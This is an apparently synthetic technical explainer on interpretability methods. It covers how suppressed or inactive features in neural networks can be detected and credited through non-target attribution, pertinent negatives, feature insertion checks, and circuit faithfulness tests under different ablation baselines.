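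In *Cause and Norm* (2009), Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe explain why people rely on norms when they look for causes. We tend to imagine replacing something abnormal with something normal, partly because this helps us find what to change. The norms can be moral, statistical, or about how a thing is supposed to work. In one example, a machine short-circuits when a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it, and people tend to name the red wire as the cause.

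A feature's usual state can differ from its default in the circuit. If most questions that people ask a model are answerable, a "can't answer" feature is usually off, but its default is on because its connections activate it unless something suppresses it. A penguin feature is both usually off and off by default. The circuit's default is more useful than the firing rate for explaining suppression, because the firing rate depends on which questions are in the reference distribution.

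A contrasting prompt reduces the number of candidates but doesn't settle these questions. It specifies a realistic alternative and shows which inactive features become active there. The penguin feature is a candidate only if the contrasting prompt activates it. Anyone who runs the same two prompts through the same transcoder gets the same list of candidates.

The analyst still has to choose the alternative, such as Batkin or Roger Federer, and decide how to report features that would have changed the output if active but that nothing in the prompt activated. A reasonable rule is to name an inactive feature individually if the prompt gives it enough positive input to fire but active features cancel that input. A single statement can cover the others, such as "Nothing in the prompt activated the features for other sports."

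The analyst's purpose also affects how much an omission matters. On the Jordan question, the "can't answer" features were off because the model knew the answer, as its developers would want. They should have been on for the Karpathy question, so someone trying to prevent made-up citations has good reason to mention that they were off.

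## Explaining a missing concept from inputs that contain it

An inactive feature gets no credit when the baseline is zero. Most remedies so far replace that baseline, but Hesse and colleagues keep it and change the input. To find out whether the lack of a spaniel's snout helped a classifier recognise an Irish setter, they compute attributions for the "Irish setter" output on photographs of other dogs. If a spaniel's snout gets negative credit in those photographs, its presence lowers the "Irish setter" score, which suggests that its absence from the setter photograph kept the score up.

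### When a neuron encodes an absence

Let f(x, C) be a neuron's activation on an image x, where C is 1 if the image contains a certain concept and 0 if it doesn't. By the definition that Hesse and colleagues give, the neuron encodes the absence of the concept in x if

f(x, 1) < f(x, 0).

The neuron can be one of the network's outputs. The concept can be any family of patterns that affect the neuron in the same way, whether or not people have a word for it.

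A neuron that encodes a concept's absence needs a negative weight from the concept's detector and a positive input, which can come from another concept, an average over the previous layer, or a constant. The toy model's "can't answer" feature, R = ReLU(1 − 2K), gets its positive input from the constant 1, so it encodes the absence of a known name.

In a network that normalises its activations, a neuron can respond to a concept's absence without a negative weight from that concept's detector. If the neuron gets positive input from every other detector, turning on the concept's detector shrinks the others' share and lowers the neuron's activation. A search for negative weights would miss this neuron.

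### Non-target attribution

Suppose a motion detector's output is rightward motion minus leftward motion, each measured as 0 or 1. On a clip with only rightward motion, the output is 1. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives all the credit to rightward motion, because leftward motion is at its baseline. On a clip with both motions, the output is 0, and rightward motion gets a credit of 1 while leftward motion gets −1. The negative weight on leftward motion therefore shows up in the credits only when the clip contains leftward motion.

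Hesse and colleagues call this *non-target attribution*, because it explains the output for one class on inputs from other classes. They assign the credit to pixels, but the same calculation works for internal features. In the toy model, the answer score is A = 3 − 4R. With a zero baseline, R gets no credit on the question about Michael Jordan, where it is 0, and a credit of −4 on the question about the invented Michael Batkin, where it is 1.

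R's clean activation is zero, so zeroing R in the Batkin run is the same as denoising it. Non-target attribution therefore shares a weakness with denoising. If the model refuses only when two "can't answer" features are both on, each can get negative credit on the Batkin question, even though turning on just one of them would not change the answer about Jordan. The negative credit also doesn't show whether anything in the Jordan question was suppressing the feature.

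The experimenter still has to find inputs that contain the missing concept. Hesse and colleagues propose *feature visualisation through minimisation*, which looks for the images, or patches of images, that activate a neuron least, rather than most as in ordinary feature visualisation. They measure the activation before the ReLU so that strong suppression remains visible. The idea of optimising an image into "a very negative example" already appears in *Feature Visualization* (2017), but Hesse and colleagues use it to identify what must be absent for a neuron to activate. For a sparse feature, the experimenter would have to minimise the feature's value before the threshold, because its activation is zero on almost every text.

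### Tests on two small networks

The first test used an untrained motion detector that Hesse and colleagues built by hand. Its first layer compares neighbouring pixels in two consecutive frames to detect motion in each direction. One output subtracts leftward from rightward motion, and the other averages them. For the subtracting output, standard integrated gradients and the most activating patch showed only rightward motion. Non-target attribution gave the leftward motion negative credit, and the least activating patch showed leftward motion. For the averaging output, which served as a control, the least activating patch had an activation of zero, correctly indicating that nothing in the data suppressed that output.

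In the second test, a two-layer network learned from 20,000 small images whether an image contained a green pixel. Every image also had between 8 and 12 red, blue or purple pixels on a black background. The trained network had the same arrangement as the construction above, with a positive connection to the "no green" output from a channel for the other colours and a negative one from a channel for green. On images without a green pixel, standard attribution credited only the other colours. Non-target attribution gave the green pixel negative credit in images that had one.

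The network also learned to lower the "green" output in response to red pixels, although red pixels don't help to tell the classes apart. A network can therefore encode an absence that isn't useful for the task. Training didn't always succeed, so these results come from the best of five runs.

### Tests on image classifiers

Hesse and colleagues then tested three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each channel or neuron in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most, pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each, and measured the average activation again.

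| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19 and ResNet-50, the least activating patches lowered the activation much more than random ones. The effect was smaller in the transformer ViT-B/16, where the measure was different because the token that summarises the image barely reacted to patches. Patches chosen by an earlier method, which labels neurons with formulas such as "A and not B", lowered the activation no more than random patches did.

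The difference from random patches was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. Hesse and colleagues conclude that most channels encode absences. But for each channel they chose the patches that activated it least from a large set of images, so we would expect the patches to suppress more than a few channels. With larger patches, the average in VGG19 fell to −0.38, so these values are from before the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Later layers may therefore receive less of the drop than the table suggests.

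Another experiment tested whether suppression changes the network's predictions. For each image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, Hesse and colleagues found the most important channel and pasted its eight least activating patches around the border. The predicted class changed in 84% of images, compared with 8% for random patches. However, a patch that suppresses a channel for one breed may show another breed, adding evidence for a different prediction. When they prevented every neuron from rising above its original activation, the prediction changed in only 8.2% of images, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Suppression alone therefore accounted for a small part of the original effect, though its effect may have been larger than measured because the experiment targeted only one channel per image.

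Channels that were important for one class often seemed to encode the absence of similar classes. For example, patches of Leonbergers, another dog breed, suppressed a channel that responded to Border Collies. This evidence is weaker, because Hesse and colleagues hand-picked three of the eight least activating patches for each illustration, and the full sets for two of the channels contained several unrelated concepts.

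### Can counterfactual explanations tell presence from absence?

Hesse and colleagues argue that ordinary counterfactual explanations generally can't explain neurons that encode absences. They tested the method from *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which shows how an image would have to change to get a different label. It takes a second image with that label and copies cells from its internal representation into that of the first image until the prediction changes. Each cell contains the values of all the channels at one location. A later method, from *Making Heads or Tails* (2022), also swaps whole cells.

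Copying a cell removes the old content and inserts new content. Suppose an "Irish setter" score is 2P − 3Q, where P detects a setter's snout and Q detects a spaniel's. On a setter, P = 1 and Q = 0, so the score is 2. Replacing the setter's snout with a spaniel's gives P = 0 and Q = 1, so the score falls by 5 to −3. This total doesn't show how much of the fall came from losing the setter's snout and how much from gaining the spaniel's.

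Patching the features one at a time separates the credit for each. Setting P to 0 lowers the score by 2, which is the credit for the setter's snout being present. Setting Q to 1 lowers it by 3, which is the credit for the spaniel's snout being absent. The objection applies to swaps that change both features, but not to counterfactual experiments in general.

The choice of measured output can also lead us to confuse presence with absence. Goyal and colleagues choose the swap that most increases the log probability of the new class. With two classes, that probability depends only on the difference between the two class scores, and *Feature Visualization* notes that the easiest way to make a class more probable is often to make the alternatives less likely. The table shows three hypothetical classifiers for the green-pixel task, where G is 1 if the image contains a green pixel and 0 otherwise.

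| What the classifier uses | "Green" score | "No green" score | Effect of changing G from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of green | 4G | 2 | "Green" rises by 4 |
| Absence of green | 0 | 2 − 4G | "No green" falls by 4 |
| Both | 2G | 2 − 2G | "Green" rises by 2 and "no green" falls by 2 |

The difference between the scores is 4G − 2 in every row, so all three classifiers give the same probabilities on every image. A method that measures only probabilities can't distinguish them. When Hesse and colleagues applied the swapping method to their trained green-pixel network, it picked out the green pixel but didn't show whether the network relied on its presence, its absence or both. An experimenter can find this out by patching G alone and recording the two scores separately. Doing so requires a separate feature for green and a realistic value to insert, and non-target attribution is one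 way to find both.

### Removing a shortcut that depends on absence

Classifiers with the same probabilities can still respond differently to further training. In a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, many benign lesions appear with a colourful sticker, which a network can learn to use as a shortcut. Hesse and colleagues recreated this by adding artificial patches to every benign image, and to no malignant ones, in a training set of 1,168 photographs.

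A standard remedy, called presence debiasing in the paper, adds a penalty during training if the patch gets credit for the "benign" score. The paper's own version, presence and absence debiasing, also penalises credit for the "malignant" score on the same images. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs.

| Training | Patches on benign images | Patches on malignant images | No patches |
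|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Presence debiasing | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Presence and absence debiasing | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Without debiasing, the network depended almost entirely on the patch. Presence debiasing helped, but the network recognised only 17% of malignant images with patches as malignant. Attribution for the "malignant" score gave the patch strong negative credit, so the patch was still acting as evidence against malignancy. The ordinary penalty covers only the "benign" score, so the patch can lower the "malignant" score without being penalised. Penalising both scores raised accuracy on malignant images with patches to 43%.

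On images without patches, the network trained with presence and absence debiasing scored 0.81, the same as a network trained without the bias, and Hesse and colleagues conclude that the method removed the bias. The results on images with patches suggest that some bias remained. A network that ignored the patches should do about equally well wherever they appear, but this one scored 0.89 with patches on benign images and 0.59 with patches on malignant ones. Presence and absence debiasing also helped when only half of the training images followed the biased pattern, and when the network was a vision transformer.

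### Pertinent negatives

An earlier method, from *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018), looks for what is missing by adding to the original input. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues borrow the term *pertinent negative* from medicine, where it means a factor whose absence is necessary for a diagnosis. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever may have flu or pneumonia, but the absence of sputum and chills points to flu.

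Their method searches for the smallest addition δ that changes the predicted class of an input x. It minimises

c·L(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂².

The loss L is high while the network still scores the original class highest. The next two terms keep the addition small and limited to a few pixels. The last term penalises unrealistic results using AE, a network trained to reproduce realistic images. The numbers c, β and γ set the relative weights of the terms. For a handwritten 3, the method found a short horizontal line at the top that would turn it into a 5.

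Dhurandhar and colleagues distinguish pertinent negatives, which are features whose absence supports the prediction, from features with negative credit, which are present and count against it. Non-target attribution uses negative credit on other inputs to infer which absences supported the original prediction.

They also applied the method to 45 invoices that a network had sorted by risk of fraud. Experts accepted the pertinent negatives for 94.7% of the invoices. For one medium-risk invoice, a small change could have led to either a lower or a higher rating, and the method returned the higher one because it was closer. The search therefore determines the alternative, whereas an experimenter using a contrasting prompt can choose it.

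*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual explanation. This is further evidence that counterfactual methods can identify missing concepts when they only add to the input. But such methods may miss suppressed features, such as the "can't answer" feature in the toy model, which is off because the question contains a known name and can only be turned on by removing that name.

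An additions-only search also needs a definition of an addition. On handwritten digits, Dhurandhar and colleagues treat a black pixel as absence and any brighter value as presence. This works because the background is black and the ink is white. Hesse and colleagues object that black pixels in a photograph can be meaningful, such as those in a dog's black nose. For colour images, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most common pixel value as absence and any change from it as an addition.

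Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, object that in a complex colour image it isn't clear which pixel value means "no information". Treating brighter pixels as an addition doesn't work either, because brightening can make a dark object vanish into a light background. They instead define an addition as an increase in a recognisable attribute, such as makeup or a fringe, with no decrease in any other. They applied this to colour photographs of faces and skin lesions. According to one explanation, a network that classified a lesion as melanoma would have called it a mole if it had been rounder. However, their method only discourages decreases, so it could still mix deletion with insertion. One of their explanations for faces involved removing a fringe.

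### Noise, cost and language models

Non-target attribution still needs a baseline. Hesse and colleagues used a zero baseline for integrated gradients in their tests on the motion detector, the green pixels and ImageNet. If part of the missing concept has the same value as the baseline, that part gets no credit, even on an image that contains the concept. Sparse features largely avoid this problem with a zero baseline, because an active feature has a nonzero activation.

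Negative credit is also noisy. When Hesse and colleagues added the patch to malignant images, the average total negative credit for the "malignant" score rose from 927 to 1,469, so almost two thirds of the final amount was present without the concept. They recommend confirming negative credit by inserting the concept, but this only approximates their definition, since adding something to a photograph covers up something else. Inserting the colourful patch with the procedure that generated the data lowered the "malignant" score by 0.67, while pasting in an image patch lowered it by 0.92.

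Penalising both scores roughly doubled the computation in the skin-lesion experiment, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. To reduce computation, Hesse and colleagues first found the ten least activating patches for each channel of ResNet-50, then computed attributions only on the images containing those patches. Negative credit averaged 178 on these images, compared with 112 on random images.

All of these experiments used image classifiers or the hand-built motion detector. Hesse and colleagues suggest that non-target attribution could reveal which concepts suppress a language model's next word, but they didn't test it. One difficulty is choosing the other inputs. A classifier's "Irish setter" score is meaningful for any photograph, but the logit of "basketball" after a line of poetry probably depends mostly on grammar. The other prompts would have to make "basketball" a plausible next word,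 and finding them would take much of the same work as choosing a contrasting prompt.

Many language models also use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, so a neuron with negative input can still send a signal. Kong et al. (2026), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, found that negative inputs to a small group of neurons help such models process grammar. An input that pushes one of these neurons far below zero may convey information, so an experimenter who reads it as simple suppression could get the neuron's role wrong.

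## Checking that the feature's absence mattered and testing the finished circuit

A claim that an inactive feature mattered usually has three parts: the feature would have changed the output if it had been on, the prompt gave it enough input to come on, and an active suppressor kept it off. Patching in the feature's value from a contrasting prompt tests only the first part. The other two must be tested separately, and a circuit that includes the feature must also be tested as a whole.

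The toy model with one suppressor can illustrate each check. K is 1 for a known name, the "can't answer" feature is R = ReLU(1 − 2K), and the answer score is A = 3 − 4R.

### Insert the feature at a strength seen on real inputs

The experimenter forces the feature on in the clean run and measures the output. The experimenter should choose a strength the feature reaches on inputs that activate it naturally, ideally the contrasting prompt, and insert it at the token where the feature fires on those inputs. Trying several strengths from the natural range helps.

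Inserting R at strength b gives an answer score of 3 − 4b, which turns negative once b passes 0.75. R reaches 1 on prompts about unknown names, so it can make the model refuse. If R never went above 0.5 on real text, it could lower the score to 1 but never reverse the answer. An experimenter who tried only b = 10 would get a score of −37 either way and couldn't distinguish the two cases. Lindsey et al. and Mazur et al. both used strengths far beyond natural activations.

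If the output doesn't change at any natural strength, the feature may be irrelevant, a later layer may compensate, the measured output may cancel the effect, or the feature may work only together with another inactive feature. Before dropping the candidate, the experimenter can switch to a measure that compares answering with refusing, and can insert the feature together with others that the contrasting prompt turns on.

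### Compare it with equally strong control features

Activating almost any feature strongly enough can change the model's answer, so the experimenter needs to know how much activating an unrelated feature would change it. Good control features are in the same layer as the tested feature, are also inactive on the clean prompt, and activate on some real text.

The controls should match the size of the disturbance as well as the activation. A sparse feature adds its activation times a fixed vector to the model's internal state, so a feature with an activation of 2 and a vector of length 3 changes that state by the same amount as one with an activation of 6 and a vector of length 1.

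In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) use the same idea when they remove components. Removing any part of a network can do some damage, so they compare each circuit with a random set of components of the same size and mix of types. They count only the extra damage as evidence that the circuit matters.

Suppose inserting the candidate feature lowers the answer score by 4. If the controls barely change the score, the effect depends on what the candidate writes. If many controls lower it by 3 or 4, the insertion is probably just breaking the model. With 99 random controls, an ordinary feature from the same pool would have the largest effect only 1% of the time. That figure doesn't apply if the experimenter chose the candidate because it had the largest effect among 200 features, since one of them had to rank first. The experimenter then has to run the comparison on prompts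 that weren't used to choose it.

Random controls don't show whether a feature is mislabeled. A feature for rare surnames could outperform all 99 of them, so the contrasting prompts should include a famous person with a rare surname.

### Read its value before the activation function

An activation of zero doesn't show why a feature is off, but the value before the ReLU and the inputs that sum to it show whether anything suppressed the feature. On the Michael Jordan prompt, R's inputs sum to −1, but they would sum to 1 without K.

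A tennis feature might have a constant of −0.5 and get 0.1 from the word "sport", for a total of −0.4. It is closer to its threshold than R, but no active feature is suppressing it. The negative constant is part of the feature's own threshold, and the prompt supplies too little evidence to overcome it. Distance from the threshold is therefore a poor measure of suppression. The experimenter has to separate the constant from the inputs that come from active features, then ask whether the feature would fire without the negative inputs.

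This check guards against labeling a feature as suppressed when nothing in the prompt would have activated it. But it only sums values from one run. In a real model, the sum is exact only if the experimenter holds attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed, and removing a suppressor may change both.

### Remove the proposed suppressor

Next, the experimenter sets the suppressor to zero in the clean run, recomputes everything after it, and records the feature's activation and the output. Zero is safer than a large negative value, which could itself activate the feature.

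| Does the feature turn on? | Does the output change? | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Suppression may explain the output, but the suppressor may also have other routes |
| Yes | No | The suppressor keeps the feature off, but this made no difference to the measured output, or something compensated |
| No | Yes | The suppressor affects the output by another route |
| No | No | The component doesn't suppress this feature, or a second suppressor still does |

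When both change, the experimenter needs one more run, removing the suppressor again but holding the feature at zero. In the toy model, A then stays at 3, so all of K's effect goes through R. Suppose instead that K also helps the answer directly, so that A = 2 + K − 4R. Removing K lowers A from 3 to −2, a fall of 5. With R held at zero, A falls only to 2. So 1 point of K's effect is direct, and the other 4 depend on R becoming active.

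Researchers can easily forget to check whether the suppressed part becomes active. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) gave contradictory statements to language models that accept both speech and text. For example, the recording might say that open stations appear in normal font while the text says that closed stations do, and the model had to choose between "open" and "closed". On questions like this one, where the answer is an adjective, Qwen2-Audio followed the recording 33% of the time. When the researchers replaced the activations of its text circuit with averages, that rose to 82%. In Ultravox, it rose from 37% to 92%.

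Cho and colleagues conclude that the text circuit actively suppresses the audio pathway. The rise alone doesn't show this, because the model had only two options and weakening support for one would favour the other. Suppose the recording adds 1 to a score, the text subtracts 2, and the model gives the recording's answer whenever the score is positive. Removing the text changes the score from −1 to 1 and reverses the answer, even though the text never affected the audio signal.

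Removing both circuits brought Qwen2-Audio to 45%, close to an even split. That result would also fit simple competition between two sources of evidence. In another experiment, copying audio activations from late layers into earlier ones raised the model's average accuracy on the recording by 16 percentage points, which suggests that it still had usable information from the recording. Showing suppression would also require finding audio features that are weak or off when the text circuit is intact and grow stronger when it is removed.

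### The faithfulness formula

Once the feature is part of a proposed circuit, the experimenter can replace everything outside the circuit with baseline values and measure how much of the behaviour remains. If m is the measured output, a common definition is

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(contrasting)) / (m(clean) − m(contrasting)).

m(clean) and m(contrasting) come from ordinary runs on the two prompts, and m(circuit) comes from a run on the clean prompt with everything outside the circuit set to its baseline. The score is 1 if the circuit keeps all the behaviour and 0 if it does no better than the full model does on the contrasting prompt.

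In the toy model, m(clean) is 3 and m(contrasting) is −1, so faithfulness is (m(circuit) + 1)/4. The table gives the score of every possible circuit under three baselines. The averages, 0.8 for K and 0.2 for R, come from the mixed set.

| Circuit | Zeros | Averages | Unknown-name run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| K | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| K and R | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If features outside the circuit are set to zero, a circuit that contains K but omits R gets a perfect faithfulness score, because R is already zero. If they are instead set to their values from the unknown-name run, R becomes 1, the answer score falls to −1, and faithfulness is 0. When the experimenter adds R to the circuit, the network computes R from K = 1, so R turns off and the score rises to 1.

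Zero ablation also gives an empty circuit a perfect faithfulness score. The constant 3 produces the whole answer score as long as R is off, and zero ablation keeps R off. Adding R alone lowers faithfulness from 1 to 0, because K is still set to zero and nothing suppresses R. A search that started with an empty circuit and kept only components that raised faithfulness would never add R or K.

With averages as the baseline, R alone scores 1, because K's average of 0.8 is still enough to keep R off. Only the circuit with both components scores 1 under all three baselines, which is a good reason to test a circuit with more than one baseline.

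The formula also varies. Wang and colleagues divided the logit difference of their indirect object circuit by the full model's, without subtracting anything from either. With the unknown-name baseline, applying that formula to the toy model's answer score gives K alone a score of −1/3 instead of 0, so readers need to know the formula as well as the score.

### How far the score moves in real models

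Miller and colleagues list six choices in any test of a circuit:

- the size of the units, such as whole layers, attention heads or sparse features
- whether to replace a unit's entire output, one connection, or one complete path from input to output
- the replacement value
- whether to patch every token position or only some
- whether to patch the clean run or the contrasting one
- whether to patch the circuit or everything outside it.

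They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

They then retested the indirect object circuit. Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with averages, at the token positions their circuit specified, and the circuit had recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time:

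- Replacing individual connections instead of whole outputs gave substantially higher scores. When they also kept to the specified token positions, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did.
- Resampled values gave lower scores than averages. The difference was statistically significant for whole outputs but not for connections.
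- Patching every token position, instead of only the specified ones, consistently lowered the score.
- Averages taken over more prompts raised the score.

The connection-level test at specified positions matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis most closely, so its scores of over 100% are worrying. Miller and colleagues suggest that a different test might have led the original researchers to include different connections.

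The order of averaging and dividing also affects the circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Calculating the percentages first also gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit.

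Averages can hide large failures on single prompts. Scores for the middle half of the indirect object prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores this extreme can occur when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average. The worst cases are especially useful for an inactive feature, because a baseline that turns the feature on for only a few prompts may hardly change the average.

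The same problem appears in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation. The published circuit did significantly better when researchers replaced connections with averages than when they resampled them. The researchers who first found the circuit had resampled whole outputs, so a connection-level test with resampling would have given them less confidence in it.

### Does the ablation define the task?

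Miller and colleagues argue that the best circuit for a set of prompts is defined only once the researcher has chosen an ablation and a metric. In the indirect object task, for example, zero ablation requires the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, while replacing activations with their average over similar prompts lets the circuit leave that mechanism out. On this view, neither circuit is wrong, because they perform different tasks.

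One reply is that a precise enough question determines which ablation to use. Someone who wants to know which parts would rebuild the behaviour from nothing should use zero ablation, and someone who assumes that a name comes next should use mean ablation. This mostly agrees with Miller and colleagues, who also ask researchers to decide what they expect the circuit to do.

Li and Janson's case for optimal ablation also starts from a particular question, so it doesn't settle which replacement to use when asking why the model didn't refuse.

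Zero ablation is a stricter test of a circuit when the behaviour depends on something active, such as the mechanism that promotes a name as the answer, but a weaker test when the behaviour depends on a feature staying off, because zeros keep that feature off without any help from the circuit. An experimenter who chooses zeros to get a complete circuit could therefore end up with one that includes the name mechanism but omits the "can't answer" feature and its suppressor.

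### Do circuits hold up under a second ablation?

In some experiments the choice of ablation makes little difference. Li and Subramani tested circuits in five Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, and two sets of school science questions.

For each task, they scored the model's components on 1,000 examples. The task's circuit contained every component that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They built one set of circuits from attention heads and MLP layers, and another from individual neurons. They used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching. Relevance patching is a variant of attribution patching that changes how gradients pass through the network.

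They then measured three things. *Reuse* is the share of a single example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. *Necessity* is how much more accuracy the model loses when the circuit is removed than when a matched random set is removed, as a share of its original accuracy. The *specificity gap* is how many more percentage points accuracy on a task falls when its own circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is removed.

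| Circuit and scoring method | Median reuse | Necessity, zeros | Necessity, averages | Specificity gap, zeros | Specificity gap, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers, relevance patching | 78.4% | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

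Using averages from the contrasting prompts of the task under test barely changed the main findings. Circuits made of heads and MLP layers contained mostly the same components from example to example, but removing one task's circuit hurt the other tasks almost as much as its own. Removing a neuron circuit hurt its own task more than the others, but few neurons recurred across examples.

The scoring method made more difference than the ablation. For heads and MLP layers, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, measured as shared components divided by all components in either circuit. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

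This robustness doesn't extend to inactive sparse features. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B with 425,984 sparse autoencoder features. On each example, only the 10,700 to 31,100 features whose activations differed between the clean and contrasting prompts could get a nonzero score. A feature that was off on the clean prompt and on in the contrasting one could therefore enter the circuit. But they tested the feature circuits by setting features to zero, which does nothing when a feature is already off. They ran the comparison with averages only for heads, MLP layers and neurons.

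The same experiment shows why a task's circuit may omit a feature that matters on one prompt. On the indirect object task, 256 features appeared in the circuits of at least half the examples, and removing all of them left accuracy at 100%. Removing the top features for each example greatly lowered the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that determine the name vary between examples. Suppressed features could also vary between examples, so an experimenter explaining one answer should check that prompt's own circuit.

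### Do different inputs give different circuits?

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou and colleagues varied the inputs but kept the task the same. Each input contains five tokens followed by a sixth, then ten unrelated tokens, then the first five again, and the model has to produce the sixth. They drew the tokens from four bands based on their frequency in the training data, plus a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC, an algorithm that removes unimportant connections one at a time, on five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. With three independent samples for each kind of input, they obtained 75 circuits.

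In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an overlap of 0.366, and two circuits from the same band overlapped only slightly more, at 0.385. Only 21–27% of the connections from a given band appeared in all three of its circuits. Nevertheless, a circuit from one sample worked about equally well on another sample from the same band, where its accuracy was 99–102% of its original value on average.

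To find out whether the bands used different mechanisms, the researchers started with a core of connections found for all five kinds of input, then added the connections found for only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others, so connections that seemed specific to one band helped the others almost as much. In all but the smallest model, connections found for at least three of the five kinds of input were enough to close at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit.

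A small advantage remained on the band where ACDC had found the connections. The table shows it in percentage points of accuracy under three ablations.

| Model | Resampled values | Zeros | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 160M | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| 410M | 1.6 | −0.1 | 6.8 |
| 1B | 2.8 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| 1.4B | 2.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

The advantage was statistically significant only with resampled values, and Makou and colleagues suggest that resampling produced it. The table only weakly supports this. With zeros, the three largest models were near chance whichever connections the circuit had, so they could hardly show an advantage. With averages, the estimated advantage for those three models was two to four times as large as with resampling, but too uncertain to be significant.

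Better evidence comes from an experiment that didn't depend on the circuits. The researchers took activations from a prompt in one band and inserted them into a run on a prompt from another. In every model except the smallest, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time, almost the same rate as when both prompts came from the same band. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement also found circuits that looked different but worked across bands. The method can detect real differences, as it did in small transformers that had learned two separate rules.

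The main result therefore holds up well for connections between attention heads and MLP layers. Makou and colleagues didn't test differences between features inside a component. An inactive feature's absence from one extracted circuit is weak evidence that it doesn't matter. The experimenter should repeat the search on several samples and keep what recurs.

They also found that a lenient test can hide missing connections. Many studies test a circuit with every connection out of its components intact, including connections the search rejected. Depending on the model, the core's accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 when only its own connections carried clean values, and from 0.51 to 0.99 when every connection out of the same components did.

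This matters for suppression because a circuit could include both K and R but omit the connection from K to R. In the strict test with the unknown-name baseline, R receives K = 0 and turns on, so faithfulness is 0. In the lenient test, R receives K = 1 and stays off, so faithfulness is 1 even though the circuit lacks the connection that explains the answer.

### What to report

Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely. If a result might involve inactive features, readers need at least the following:

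- **The contrast.** Give both prompts, or the rule that generates the pairs, and say what the model does on each.
- **The reference distribution.** Name the set of inputs behind any average or resampled value, its size, and how often the feature fires in it.
- **The direction.** Say whether the patch went into the clean run or the contrasting run, and whether it replaced the circuit or everything outside it.
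- **The metric.** Give the formula, including anything it subtracts, the tokens it compares, and the spread across prompts.
- **The inactive features that could have gained credit.** List those that are off on the clean prompt and have a non-zero baseline, or give their number if the list is long.
- **The result under a second baseline.** Choose one that would give different inactive features a chance, and report the disagreements.
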